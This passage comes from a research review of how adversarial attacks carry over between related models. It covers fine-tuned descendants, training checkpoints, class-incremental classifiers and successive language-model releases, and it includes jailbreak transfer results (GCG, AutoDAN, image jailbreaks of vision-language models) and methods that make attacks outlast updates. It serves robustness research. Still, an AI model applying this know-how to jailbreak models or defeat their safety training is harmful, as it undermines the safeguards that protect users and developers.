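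When the owner freezes the base and trains only an output layer, every version computes the same hidden representation φ(x) and multiplies it by its own weights w. An altered image shifts φ(x) identically in all of them, so one version can avoid an error that another makes only because their weights differ. Attacks on hidden layers should also carry over because the versions share their hidden coordinates, although Gupta and colleagues found such attacks almost useless between independently trained models.

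### Separating shared weights from shared data

To separate the two causes, an experimenter needs pairs of models that share their starting weights, their training data, both or neither. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, made an early, partial version of this comparison with small networks that read digits. In one test, they trained network A on the 60,000 images of MNIST and network B on only 74 images of USPS, another set of handwritten digits. They computed a one-step attack on A, with a budget equivalent to about 16/255, and tried it on B, counting only images that B classified correctly when clean.

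| How the two networks started | Success on network B |
|---|---|
| Separate random weights | Under 20% |
| A common base, trained on 604,000 images of coloured digits | 29.4% |
| B started from the finished A | 82.5% |

The common base raised success by about ten points, far less than starting B from A itself. Training on 74 images probably could not move B far from A, which would explain the larger increase. Starting from A also mixes the two causes, because A's weights already reflect what A learned from MNIST.

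Fine-tuning had the opposite effect on direct attacks, raising accuracy under a one-step attack from 50.9% to 85.0% in another pair. A fine-tuned network can thus be harder to fool directly but easier to fool with adversarial examples from its parent, so retained success is higher than raw success suggests. When B started from A, the attack from A did more damage than the direct one, which suggests, by Carlini and colleagues' check, that the direct attack was weak.

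Zhang and colleagues also found an exception. On two sets of coloured digits, transfer was weaker, relative to a direct attack, when the models shared a base trained on MNIST than when they were trained independently. They suspect that MNIST's handwritten digits were too unlike the new data. In a separate test, attacks on an MNIST classifier worked better when crafted on a parent trained on USPS than on one trained on coloured digits. This fits the prediction that fine-tuning on similar data changes the gradient less.

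The table sorts these and earlier experiments by what the two models share.

| | Same training data | Different training data |
|---|---|---|
| Same starting weights | No attack tests; Neyshabur and colleagues compared weights and features | Zhang and colleagues (common base); some pairs of Mamede and colleagues |
| Different starting weights | Kurakin and colleagues; Ravikumar and colleagues; some pairs of Mamede and colleagues | Szegedy and colleagues (separate halves); Papernot and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues (random weights); some pairs of Mamede and colleagues |

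Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained base share its pretraining data as well as its weights. Testing the effect of shared weights alone would require two models that start from the same random weights and train on separate data. Neyshabur and colleagues' result for random starts suggests that such a pair would gain little from the shared starting weights.

The only recent measurements in the table come from Mamede and colleagues, who tested 60 deepfake detectors that all began from pretrained weights. They used AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, and CW-EOT, whose examples must keep fooling the source model after small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and added noise. Both attacks had a budget of 8/255. Over all pairs of different detectors, success averaged 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT. The table shows how many percentage points higher success was when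 source and target shared a property.

| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Manipulated training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Only the broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Mamede and colleagues did not separately estimate the gain from identical starting weights, which require both the same design and the same pretraining. Counting their matched comparisons gives a partial estimate.

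The researchers trained each configuration once, so any two detectors with the same training images differed in design or pretraining, and therefore in starting weights. The 19.0 points under CW-EOT are thus the effect of shared training images without shared starting weights. They may understate that effect, because all the detectors trained on the same genuine photographs and only the manipulated ones differed.

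Shared pretraining also raised CW-EOT's success between detectors that had no weights in common. Of the 870 comparisons, 750 involved detectors of different designs, which cannot share weights. Even if shared pretraining had raised success by the full 100 points in the other 120, the average gain across the 750 would still be more than 8 points.

AutoAttack depended much more on the weights. In 40 of the 90 comparisons behind its 22.3-point gain, detectors of the same design also had the same pretraining, and so identical starting weights. In the other 50, they shared only the design. AutoAttack succeeded only 2% to 3% of the time between detectors with different pretraining, which limits the average gain in those 50 comparisons to about 18 points. The average gain in the 40 comparisons with identical starting weights must therefore be at least 28 points.

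The shares of the carry-over that come from weights and from data therefore depend on the attack. AutoAttack only has to fool the source model, so it probably exploits details of that model's weights that a closely related model inherits. CW-EOT has to leave a margin and survive distortion, which probably makes it rely more on patterns that any detector learns from similar images. The study used one training run per configuration, so it cannot show how much these gains would vary by chance.

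### Attacks through public image encoders

An attacker who has only the base model may have no wrong answer to push towards, because the base may have no output layer, or one with different classes from its descendants. The attacker therefore usually chooses pixel changes that move the base's hidden representation as far as possible from that of the clean image, so that a descendant's output layer can no longer classify it correctly.

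Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, used pretrained encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of features) to make a single perturbation that fools classifiers built on them across all images. The encoders had learned from unlabelled images. With the perturbation limited to 10/255, average success on classifiers built from ImageNet encoders ranged from 67% to 83%, depending on the pretraining method. The attack still worked after full fine-tuning, and also when the attacked encoder and the target's encoder had learned from different datasets and so shared no starting weights. Zhou and colleagues observed that fine-tuning can move the boundary between classes far enough to return a weakly altered image to its correct class, so their attack pushes images further away.

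*Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect of the fine-tuning method most clearly. The experiment started from vision transformers that others had pretrained on ImageNet in three ways, and adapted each to ten image datasets by full fine-tuning, LoRA and AdaptFormer. The attack searches for the layers of the base model whose features it can disturb most and targets those. Zheng, Ma and colleagues compared it with an older feature attack, NRDM, and with PAP, which uses one perturbation for all images. The table gives errors on attacked images at a perturbation size of 10/255, averaged over datasets and base models.

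| Attack on the base | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream Transfer Attack | 93.1% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| NRDM | 82.5% | 85.8% | 92.5% |
| PAP | 50.7% | 63.2% | 66.5% |

All three attacks worked better when the base stayed frozen, as expected from the gradient argument. The gap was 12 to 16 points for PAP but only two points for the strongest attack, which had little room left to improve. Random guessing on a ten-class dataset gives a 90% error rate, so the strongest attack often left the classifier performing close to chance.

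The averages don't show how much the results depend on the new data. On photographs of house numbers, which look little like ImageNet pictures, the strongest attack caused 37% errors after full fine-tuning of DINO, a base pretrained without labels, compared with 78% after LoRA and 90% after AdaptFormer. The order reversed for AugReg, a base pretrained with labels, with 90% errors after full fine-tuning, 82% after LoRA and 77% after AdaptFormer. Keeping the base frozen, as LoRA and AdaptFormer do, therefore does not guarantee better transfer.

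Zheng and colleagues counted errors that the classifiers also make on clean images and did not compare the attacks with direct ones, so their figures do not measure retained success. They also did not test attacks made on models unrelated to the target, so the results show that the attacks survive fine-tuning, but not that shared weights are the reason. When the base model had been adversarially trained, attack success fell below 30% after full fine-tuning and below 45% after LoRA. The owner's choice of base model therefore matters more than the choice of fine-tuning method.

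These attacks were untargeted. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) extends the approach to attacks that must make a model output a chosen label when the attacker does not know the model's task.

### When an unrelated source works as well

CLIP is an image encoder trained to match pictures with captions, and many systems use it as a component. In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) attacked more than 20 of these systems with image changes of at most 8/255, computed only on public CLIP encoders. The two source encoders were ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, and ConvNeXt-L, a larger convolutional network. Both were trained on captioned web images, but they share no weights because their designs differ.

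Shared weights aren't the whole explanation, because the source that matched the target's own encoder didn't always work best. It usually did on segmentation, the task of labelling every region of an image, but two segmentation systems built on the smaller transformer were exceptions. The matching source reduced their accuracy, measured from 0 to 100 by how well the labelled regions overlap the true ones, from 46.9 to 8.3 and from 41.3 to 9.1, while the convolutional source reduced it to 6.3 and 7.6. The convolutional source also reduced accuracy more than the matching one on all five object detectors that Hu and colleagues list with a ViT-B/16 encoder.

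Another test varied the source's design and pretraining separately. The table shows the segmentation accuracy of two systems, one with a ViT-B encoder and one with a ConvNeXt-L encoder. "Captions" means CLIP's pretraining, and "labels" means ordinary classification training on ImageNet.

| Source of the attack | System with ViT-B | System with ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.2 | 63.2 |
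| Same design, captions | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Same design, labels | 24.4 | 40.4 |
| Other design, captions | 23.3 | 34.4 |
| Other design, labels | 35.7 | 52.4 |

A source of the other design that had also learned from captions did 54% and 46% as much damage as the matching source. Shared weights can't explain that damage, so it must come from the similar pretraining. A source of the same design that had learned from labels did 52% and 36% as much, and one that differed in both design and pretraining did 25% and 17%.

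The remaining damage may come from shared weights, but this experiment cannot prove it. Hu and colleagues matched sources to targets by architecture, and some architectures have several sets of CLIP weights, so a matched pair may not have started from the same weights. They also fine-tuned the ConvNeXt-L source on ImageNet before attacking. Its attacks remained about as effective, so fine-tuning had barely changed the weaknesses the source shared with the other systems.

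*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes images computed on a group of public CLIP models that also fool commercial models whose weights and training data are not public. The paper attributes this to perturbations that encode the features of a concept and so do not depend on any one model's decision boundary. If so, replacing the base model would not remove the weakness as long as the new one represents images in a similar way.

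### Fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuned language models also inherit weaknesses from their base model, but plain attacks lose more of their effect in the transfer. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, fine-tuned eight public chat models on five tasks each, including instruction following, coding and mathematics. They tested 100 harmful requests, each with text that an automated search had optimized to get past the model's refusals. They used two search methods, GCG, which uses gradients, and AutoDAN, which evolves the text by trial and selection. The table compares attacks computed directly on each fine-tuned model with attacks computed on its public base, averaged over the five tasks.

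| Base | GCG, direct | GCG, from base | Retained | AutoDAN, direct | AutoDAN, from base | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.4% | 24.4% | 51% | 15.8% | 6.2% | 39% |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.6% | 9.4% | 32% | 7.0% | 2.8% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.8% | 12.4% | 36% | 47.0% | 19.4% | 41% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43.8% | 17.2% | 39% | 100% | 78.6% | 79% |
| Qwen 7B | 48.4% | 17.8% | 37% | 82.0% | 52.4% | 64% |
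| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.0% | 30.0% | 51% | 89.4% | 60.6% | 68% |
| Gemma 7B | 65.0% | 24.4% | 38% | 53.6% | 28.2% | 53% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 70.2% | 39.6% | 56% | 87.4% | 50.4% | 58% |

GCG attacks built on the base model were between a third and a little over half as successful on the fine-tuned model as attacks built directly on it. AutoDAN attacks had a higher ratio for every base except the smaller Llama 2, probably because GCG's use of gradients ties its text more closely to one set of weights. The true ratios may be somewhat higher, because Tan and colleagues count a transferred attack only if it also worked on the base, which leaves out prompts that failed there but succeeded on the fine-tuned model. The eight bases date from 2023 and 2024, and today's models may differ.

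A shared base still gave an advantage in tests by Tan and colleagues, where GCG prompts optimized on a model's own base transferred better than prompts from unrelated bases. In a separate comparison, GCG prompts optimized without the target's base did worse than prompts from the base in six of eight cases. The exceptions were the smaller Llama 2, where the outside prompts succeeded 40.2% of the time and prompts from the base 24.4%, and DeepSeek, where the two rates were nearly equal.

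Whether an adversarial prompt would still work after fine-tuning was partly predictable beforehand. For the smaller Llama 2, a simple classifier using only the base model's hidden layers predicted this with about 75% accuracy or better from the middle layers onward, even when the new task was mathematics and the classifier had been trained on other kinds of task. A model's owner could use a similar test to estimate which known attacks will still work after the next round of fine-tuning.

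Vision-language models can also keep a base model's weaknesses after fine-tuning, even when ordinary attacks made on the base stop working. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) reports that ordinary PGD images rarely transfer between fine-tuned versions of Qwen2-VL, an open model that takes both pictures and text, because the images are overfitted to the base's exact weights. An attack that simulates the effects of fine-tuning while it optimizes the image succeeded more than 86.5% of the time on such versions, including some that their developers had tuned for safety.

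## How an attack fades as one model keeps training

A few research teams have saved copies of one model during training, computed attacks on an early copy and tried them on later ones. This shows how an attack weakens as training continues, while comparing finished versions shows only how much of it survives an update. Attacks that only had to cause some error lasted far longer than those that had to produce a particular output.

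### Neighbouring epochs

Attacks hardly fade between neighbouring epochs near the end of adversarial training. In their work on faster adversarial training, Zheng and colleagues computed attacks on the model from each of the three epochs before the last, then tested them on the final model. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attacks caused more than 93% as many errors on the final model as on the model they were computed on. That percentage was higher than for attacks from networks trained in the same way with other seeds.

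Because so little of the effect disappeared between epochs, Zheng and colleagues could build up an attack over several epochs. They started each epoch's attack from the previous epoch's perturbation and added a single gradient step. On CIFAR-10, ten steps, each computed on the model from a different epoch, raised the final model's loss as much as an ordinary 12-step attack on the final model. On MNIST, 40 steps over 40 epochs matched an ordinary 35-step attack.

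Perturbations from early epochs were an exception. They soon became useless, so the method discards its stored perturbations at regular intervals and starts again.

### An attack image after two more epochs

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, saw a much faster decline early in training. They optimized a single image so that a model shown it would comply with harmful requests, with no limit on how much each pixel could change. Claude 3 Opus rated each reply from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to the person asking), and they rescaled the ratings to 0–100%.

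They computed the image on a model that had trained for one epoch, then showed it to copies of the same model after 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 epochs on the same data. The score fell as the number of additional training steps grew. It was about 87.5% on the attacked copy and about 40% on the three-epoch copy, against a baseline of about 30% for a model that nobody had attacked. The share of the attack's effect that survived is

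retained excess = (40 − 30) / (87.5 − 30) ≈ 17%

Two more passes through the same data removed more than four fifths of the attack's effect. Without subtracting the baseline, the ratio would be 46%, which would greatly overstate how much of the effect survived. The denominator is the attack's score on the old copy, not the score of a fresh attack on the new one. This choice probably matters little, because fresh attacks succeeded on every model Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

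The 17% is a rough figure. Schaeffer and colleagues report that random variation in the models' replies moved such scores by about 10 points even without an attack, which is as large as the gap that remained at three epochs. The retained excess would be 24% if the true baseline were 25%, and 10% if it were 35%. An exponential curve through the two end points has a half-life of about 0.8 epochs, but that figure may not hold for later epochs, when weights usually change less.

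Two further experiments used models that started from identical weights in all three parts, including the same randomly initialized connector. In the first, the attacked model was trained on one dataset, and three sister models were trained on that dataset plus one or two others. In the second, the sister model differed only in its training procedure. The attacked model's connector and language model were trained together from the start, while the sister's connector was trained alone before both parts were trained together.

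| Difference from the attacked model | Score without the attack | Score with the old image | Retained excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two more epochs on the same data | about 30% | about 40% | about 17% |
| Additional training datasets | about 15% | 40% to 60% | 34% to 62% |
| Connector trained alone first | not given | no transfer | about none |

Although the sister models with additional data are not successors of the attacked model, they resemble what an owner gets by retraining from the same starting point on a larger dataset. The attack remained more effective against them than it did after two more epochs of training. Adding data may therefore weaken an old attack less than extra training steps do, but the experiments did not match the number of steps.

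Changing the training procedure removed the attack's effect completely, even though both models started from the same weights. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that training the connector alone first is equivalent to starting the joint training with a different connector. This fits Gupta and colleagues' explanation that differences between connectors stop altered images from transferring.

Images did not transfer at all between models that were less closely related, even when both used the same image encoder or the same language model. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the optimizer has so many possible images to choose from that it can easily find one that works on one set of weights and no other. The number of possible 512 by 512 pixel images has almost 1.9 million digits, while the number of possible 20-token text attacks has about a hundred digits.

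Attacking several close relatives together restored most of the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues took nine models (the five copies from different epochs, the three with additional data and the one with the different procedure), held one out and computed an image on the other eight. The held-out model's score came close to the maximum in every case except the model with the different procedure. For every target except the three-epoch copy, which was the last one saved, the eight included copies from later in training, which a real attacker would not have. An attacker with several earlier versions could thus undo much of the decline seen when attacking a single version, although the models with additional data also helped in this test.

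### Classifiers that gain classes

Kim and Lee (2025) followed classifiers over longer sequences of updates in *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning*. In class-incremental learning, a classifier learns a few classes at a time and must still recognise the old ones. Kim and Lee split MNIST into five stages of two digits each and CIFAR-100 into ten stages of ten classes each, and saved the model after every stage. They computed untargeted attacks on each saved model and tried them on the final one.

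Let x be a clean test image with label y, xₐ the adversarial example computed on the model from stage a, and f the final model. Their attack success rate is

success from stage a = (number with f(x) = y and f(xₐ) ≠ y) / (number with f(x) = y)

Both counts cover test images of the classes learned up to stage a. The formula leaves out images that the final model misclassifies without an attack, so ordinary errors, including those from forgetting, do not count as attack successes.

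All four update methods in the study keep a small memory of old training images to counteract forgetting. The table gives results for CIFAR-100 with a budget of 8/255. The last two columns show retained success, calculated with the same kind of attack in the denominator.

| Update method | Attack | Direct success | Retained, one stage later | Retained, nine stages later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | One step | 83.6% | 98% | 83% |
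| iCaRL | AutoAttack | 92.8% | 71% | 70% |
| GDumb | One step | 80.2% | 121% | 87% |
| GDumb | AutoAttack | 96.8% | 75% | 11% |
| ER-ACE | One step | 79.5% | 100% | 105% |
| ER-ACE | AutoAttack | 86.2% | 56% | 51% |
| ER-AML | One step | 74.5% | 98% | 98% |
| ER-AML | AutoAttack | 83.5% | 45% | 33% |

(The 83% for iCaRL comes from success rates of 0.697 and 0.836. Kim and Lee's text attributes these two numbers to GDumb, but their table lists them under iCaRL.)

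One-step attacks barely faded while the number of classes grew tenfold. Ratios above 100% are a sign that the direct one-step attack was weak. PGD was not much better in this study because Kim and Lee set its step size to the budget divided by the number of steps, so a pixel could reach the limit only if its gradient kept the same sign at every step. AutoAttack was the strongest direct attack on all four final models, so its success rate is a better denominator. After nine updates, the one-step examples from the first stage still had 72% to 97% of AutoAttack's success rate.

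AutoAttack's examples lost between a quarter and a little over half of their success after one update. For iCaRL and ER-ACE, the next eight updates reduced their success very little further. This single drop followed by a plateau resembles the pattern expected from retraining with a new seed, even though these models kept training the same weights. A likely reason is that AutoAttack stops at the first example that works, which may be only just past the decision boundary.

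These ratios compare different sets of images, because an attack from the first stage is scored only on the first ten classes, while the direct attack is scored on all hundred. The model learned those ten classes longest ago and may recognise them by the slimmest margins, which would make old attacks look more durable than they are. Kim and Lee also did not test random noise of the same size, so the final model may have misclassified some images because it was fragile, not because the old attack's direction was still effective.

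The MNIST results deserve less weight because the attacks were probably weaker than intended. With a budget of 0.3, direct attacks fooled the final iCaRL model on 95% of images but the other three models on only 13% to 19%. The lower rates are not far above the 10.7% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, and networks without that training should be much easier to fool. One-step attacks retained 81% of their success over four updates with iCaRL, 56% to 58% with GDumb and ER-ACE, and 14% with ER-AML.

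### A method that starts again at every stage

GDumb offers a partial control for the effect of inherited weights. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania designed it as a simple baseline that stores a class-balanced sample of the images seen so far and trains a network from scratch on that sample alone. *Gradient-Matching Coresets for Rehearsal-Based Continual Learning* (2022) likewise describes GDumb as reinitializing the model whenever new data arrives, whereas experience replay, the basis of ER-ACE and ER-AML, keeps training the same weights. Successive GDumb models therefore share data but no trained weights. Kim and Lee do not specify whether each restart drew new random weights or reused the original ones, but Neyshabur and colleagues' result for random starts suggests that the choice would make little difference.

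One-step attacks on GDumb retained 87% of their success over nine updates, about as much as with iCaRL, although iCaRL inherits its weights and GDumb does not. If inherited weights were the main reason that old attacks keep working, attacks on GDumb should have faded much faster than attacks on the other methods. Something other than the weights must have kept these attacks working, perhaps the shared design and the same kind of images, or the fragility of a final model trained on few images per class.

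With AutoAttack, the restart did seem to matter over the long run. Examples from the first stage retained 11% with GDumb and 33% to 70% with the methods that kept their weights. Some of that gap may instead come from the data, because GDumb's memory has a fixed size and discards old images as new classes arrive. If the memory was full from the beginning, 90% of the final model's training images had also been used to train the stage-9 model, but only 10% had been used for the stage-1 model.

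The overlap in stored images does not fully explain these results either. It rose from 30% at stage 3 to 80% at stage 8, yet AutoAttack's retained success stayed between 51% and 57% over those stages. The one-step result for stage 9 is also suspicious. Success on the final model jumped from 71.3% for attacks from stage 8 to 97.2% for attacks from stage 9, well above the 80.2% of the direct attack. Kim and Lee do not discuss the jump, and no plausible change in overlap would produce it. The most cautious conclusion is that one-step attacks do not need inherited weights to keep working after this kind of update, while the evidence on stronger attacks is unclear.

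### Why old attacks work better forwards than backwards

Kim and Lee tested PGD attacks on the last two MNIST stages and found that they transferred better from the earlier stage to the later one than in the opposite direction.

| Attack | iCaRL | GDumb | ER-ACE | ER-AML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed on stage 4, tried on stage 5 | 94.1% | 10.9% | 11.8% | 12.7% |
| Computed on stage 5, tried on stage 4 | 84.3% | 4.7% | 10.8% | 9.4% |

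Similarity between the models cannot explain the difference between the two directions, because it is the same in both, as Wu and colleagues pointed out. Kim and Lee did find that attacks transferred better between more similar stages, whether they measured similarity by weights or by hidden representations. But each comparison uses four earlier stages of one small network, and anything else that changes steadily from stage to stage would produce the same correlation.

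They attribute the asymmetry to the loss being steeper in later models. On MNIST, the average length of the input gradient grew at each stage, as did a measure of how sharply the loss bends when the last layer's weights change. In the first-order formula for transfer, a longer gradient in the target model means a larger rise in loss, so an attack does more damage when the later model is the target. Later models also have more classes, so their decision boundaries have to divide the same space more finely.

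Raw success can therefore stay high, or even rise, as a model gains classes, because the model becomes easier to fool in general. With ER-ACE on CIFAR-100, one-step attacks from the first stage fooled the final model on 83.6% of the counted images, compared with 79.3% for attacks from stage 9. Retained success removes much of this effect. Kim and Lee also tried three kinds of adversarial training adapted to class-incremental learning. All three made old attacks less successful on CIFAR-100, but one-step attacks from stage 9 still fooled the final model on nearly half of the images.

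### Targeted attacks that outlive fewer updates

Targeted attacks fade much faster under the same kind of update. In *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, again in ten stages of ten classes. Their attacker has white-box access only to the first version and knows the names of all the classes that later versions will learn, but has none of the training data. The attacker tries to find a single perturbation that makes any image look like one chosen class from the first ten. The perturbation budget was 32/255, four times Kim and Lee's.

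Existing targeted attacks mostly failed by the time the model had learned about 30 additional classes. Even an attack designed to imitate general features of the target class kept its success rate above 20% for no more than 30 new classes. Liu and colleagues attribute this to drift in the regions that the model assigns to the old classes. The perturbation then pushes images towards the wrong region, or towards none.

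Liu and colleagues' summary measure averages the success rate over all ten versions, including the one on which the attacker computed the perturbation, so an attack that always worked on the first version and never again would score 10%. The table compares a standard iterated gradient attack with momentum against their attack, SAE, for five of the nine update methods they tested. The last row averages all nine.

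| Update method | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Momentum attack, CIFAR-100 | SAE, CIFAR-100 | Momentum attack, ImageNet-100 | SAE, ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on new classes only | 26.2% | 7.3% | 9.4% | 9.8% | 6.0% |
| Replay of stored images | 58.4% | 13.4% | 37.6% | 9.4% | 18.9% |
| iCaRL | 62.9% | 17.9% | 36.5% | 11.1% | 21.7% |
| DER | 70.9% | 36.9% | 63.1% | 26.2% | 32.6% |
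| PodNet | 55.7% | 44.2% | 85.3% | 68.0% | 83.9% |
| Average of nine methods | 59.6% | 21.6% | 50.1% | 20.8% | 29.7% |

The update method mattered as much as the attack. The model that trained only on new classes forgot the old ones, including the target class, so the attack could no longer produce that label. DER adds new parts to the network for new classes. PodNet uses distillation, a training penalty for departing from the previous version's behaviour, and it preserved old attacks best. Liu and colleagues note that methods of this kind preserve the old model's gradients, which the attacker relied on. Preserving a model's old abilities may therefore also keep it vulnerable to old attacks.

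SAE lasts longer because it aims at features that any model should associate with the target class. It uses CLIP, which matches pictures with text, to move the altered image towards the name of the target class and away from the names of the other classes, while also lowering the first model version's loss for the target class. When crafting the perturbation, it drops images that already resemble the target and randomly rotates, scales and shifts the rest, so that the perturbation cannot depend on one exact arrangement of pixels.

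Liu and colleagues removed these parts one at a time on CIFAR-100. Attacks that used only the first version's gradients had an average success rate of 21.6%. Adding the guidance from CLIP raised it by 21.2 points, while selecting and varying the practice images without CLIP raised it by only 1.5 points. Using both raised it to 50.1%. The gain from CLIP fits Ilyas and colleagues' view that transfer comes from patterns in the data.

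SAE averaged 35.5% over the two datasets and the versions after the first, compared with 6.7% for the six other attacks. This gap overstates how much better SAE lasts, because some of the other attacks were weak from the start. Three of them scored below 10% with every update method on CIFAR-100, so they cannot have worked reliably even on the first version, and their low scores are not evidence that they faded.

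SAE's durability also depended on the target. Averaged over five update methods, it was 87% for bicycles and 77% for skyscrapers, but 18% for clouds and 26% for shrews. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to some classes being easily confused in meaning with others. Halving the budget to 16/255 lowered the average for skyscrapers from 77% to 54%. With the replay method and iCaRL, success became unstable once the model had learned about 70 classes, probably because their fixed-size memory then held too few images of the old classes.

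### Why untargeted attacks persist

Liu and colleagues left out untargeted attacks, arguing that a large enough perturbation will mislead such models anyway. The two studies can be roughly compared because both used CIFAR-100 in ten stages and included iCaRL. Kim and Lee's untargeted PGD examples from the first stage fooled the final model on 70% of images at 8/255. At four times that budget, Liu and colleagues' targeted momentum attack averaged 17.9% success over all ten versions. If it always worked on the first version, it averaged only about 9% on the other nine. The attacker's goal doesn't explain the whole gap, because the networks differed and the targeted attack had to use one perturbation for every image.

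Much of it follows from what each attack needs. Write s for the scores that the new version gives to the attacked image, y for the correct class and t for the attacker's target:

untargeted success: the highest score among all classes except y is above s(y)

targeted success: s(t) is above the highest score among all classes except t

Adding a class to the model can only help an untargeted attack, because it is one more wrong answer that might outscore the correct one, but it can only hurt a targeted attack, because the target class has to outscore it too. Suppose an attacked image of a dog scores 4 for dog and 6 for the target class, cat. If an update adds a wolf class that scores 7 on the same image and changes nothing else, the untargeted attack still succeeds but the targeted attack fails.

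Forgetting widens the gap between untargeted and targeted attacks. As a model forgets an old class, its score for that class drops, so untargeted attacks on images of that class become easier and targeted attacks aimed at that class become harder. Both effects come from adding classes, so they do not explain why Schaeffer and colleagues' attack image faded when the model kept training on the same data. That attack was in effect targeted, however, because it had to draw out a particular kind of reply, not just a wrong one.

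An untargeted attack also tolerates more change in direction. The old perturbation only has to keep pushing the image away from its correct class, and the image may land in a different wrong class in each version. A targeted perturbation has to keep pushing the image toward one region, which moves with every update. The observed persistence of untargeted attacks therefore partly reflects images that stay misclassified, but not always as the same class. This distinction disappears when there are only two classes, as when a stored file has to pass as harmless, and neither study shows how long such an attack would last.

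### Robustness lost in an update

An update can also make a model vulnerable to attacks on inputs where the old version resisted them. Angioni and colleagues measured these cases, called robustness negative flips, by recomputing the attack on each version. They ranked seven published, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers by their errors under a 50-step attack at 8/255, and treated each replacement of one model by another as an update.

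Even when the new model was more robust than the old one, between 2.5% and 6.3% of the test images went from safe to vulnerable. In one replacement, errors under attack fell from 44.1% to 40.7% because about 8.7% of the images became safe while 5.3% became vulnerable. The old model had resisted attacks on 56% of the images, and roughly one in eleven of those became vulnerable. Hardly any of these cases arose because the new model misclassified the clean image, which accounted for at most about 0.03% of CIFAR-10 images.

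The models differ in design and training, so each update replaces the old model rather than continuing its training. But Angioni and colleagues also fine-tuned each new model for 12 epochs with methods meant to make updates less disruptive. Positive-congruent training (PCT) fine-tunes on clean images and penalises departures from the old model's scores, most heavily on images that the old model classified correctly. A variant, PCAT, does the same with adversarial examples. Their own method, RCAT, also trains on adversarial examples, but penalises departures from the published new model on all examples and from the old model on those the old model resisted. The table continues with the replacement described above.

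| Model | Clean errors | Errors under attack | Images that lost protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 15.5% | 44.1% | |
| New model as published | 12.9% | 40.7% | 5.3% |
| New model after PCT | 5.4% | 84.1% | 40.4% |
| New model after PCAT | 8.8% | 47.0% | 8.4% |
| New model after RCAT | 11.8% | 40.5% | 4.9% |

Training with PCT for twelve epochs on clean images gave by far the best accuracy and destroyed most of the robustness. This is an extreme case, but PCT also raised errors under attack by an average of 15 points over ten CIFAR-10 updates and 22.5 points over four ImageNet updates. RCAT kept errors under attack about level on CIFAR-10 and lowered them slightly on ImageNet. *REPLICANT* found a similar loss of robustness in malware detectors, where updates on clean samples undid an earlier defence.

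An attacker with access to the new version would have good reason to compute new attacks on inputs where attacks used to fail. Inputs can also keep losing protection over successive updates. Angioni and colleagues applied each method to four ImageNet updates in a row, using each result as the old model for the next update. Under PCT, the share of images that lost protection was 6.1%, 18.3%, 15.3% and 27.2%. Under RCAT, it stayed between 1.6% and 2.0%.

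## Successive releases of language models

A new release of a language model can change almost everything that the earlier experiments held fixed. Developers pretrain a network to predict text, then teach it to follow instructions and add safety training that rewards it for refusing harmful requests. A release may repeat only the later training on the old pretrained network, or it may use a new one with different data, size and architecture. Companies that keep their weights private seldom disclose which.

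Developers also train against attacks they already know. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI has used automated attackers in training each of its production models since GPT-5.2. The software around the model can also change. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 (2026), a filter could block a request and pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered instead. An old attack may therefore succeed less often because of new weights, training against that kind of attack, or a new filter, so the drop cannot be credited to retraining alone.

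Retained success does not fully solve this problem, because it does not show whether an attack faded by accident or because the developer trained the model to resist it. Separating these causes would require two sets of equally strong attacks, only one of which the developer had seen.

Most attacks on language models have no perturbation budget. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it should refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads while working, such as an email or web page. Both are in effect targeted attacks, like the attack image of Schaeffer and colleagues.

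### Versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen

*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2026), first posted in 2023 and since extended, is the broadest comparison of versions, covering GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, three generations of Llama and four of Qwen. It compares how well versions withstand attacks, but does not test whether an attack developed on one version works on the next.

| Test | Where the attacks came from | What counts as withstanding them |
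|---|---|---|
| Classifying text | Existing sets of altered instructions and questions, made on small models such as T5 | Giving the right label |
| Jailbreaks | Three automated searches, run against each version | Refusing |
| False answers | Written by another model, Mistral-7B | Choosing the true answer over the false one |

The classification test is the closest to replaying a stored attack, because every version received the same altered text. The table shows how accurately three successive versions of GPT-3.5 labelled sentences as positive or negative.

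| GPT-3.5 version | Unaltered text | Altered instructions | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0613 | 87.4% | 55.6% | 36% |
| 1106 | 18.9% | 3.8% | 80% |
| 0125 | 74.2% | 43.0% | 42% |

Liu, Cong and colleagues found that version 1106 often ignored the required answer format, which may explain why it looks far less robust than its predecessor. It scored 18.9% on unaltered text, where guessing would score about 50%, so poor judgement of the sentences cannot explain that score. It was the best of the three versions at resisting jailbreaks.

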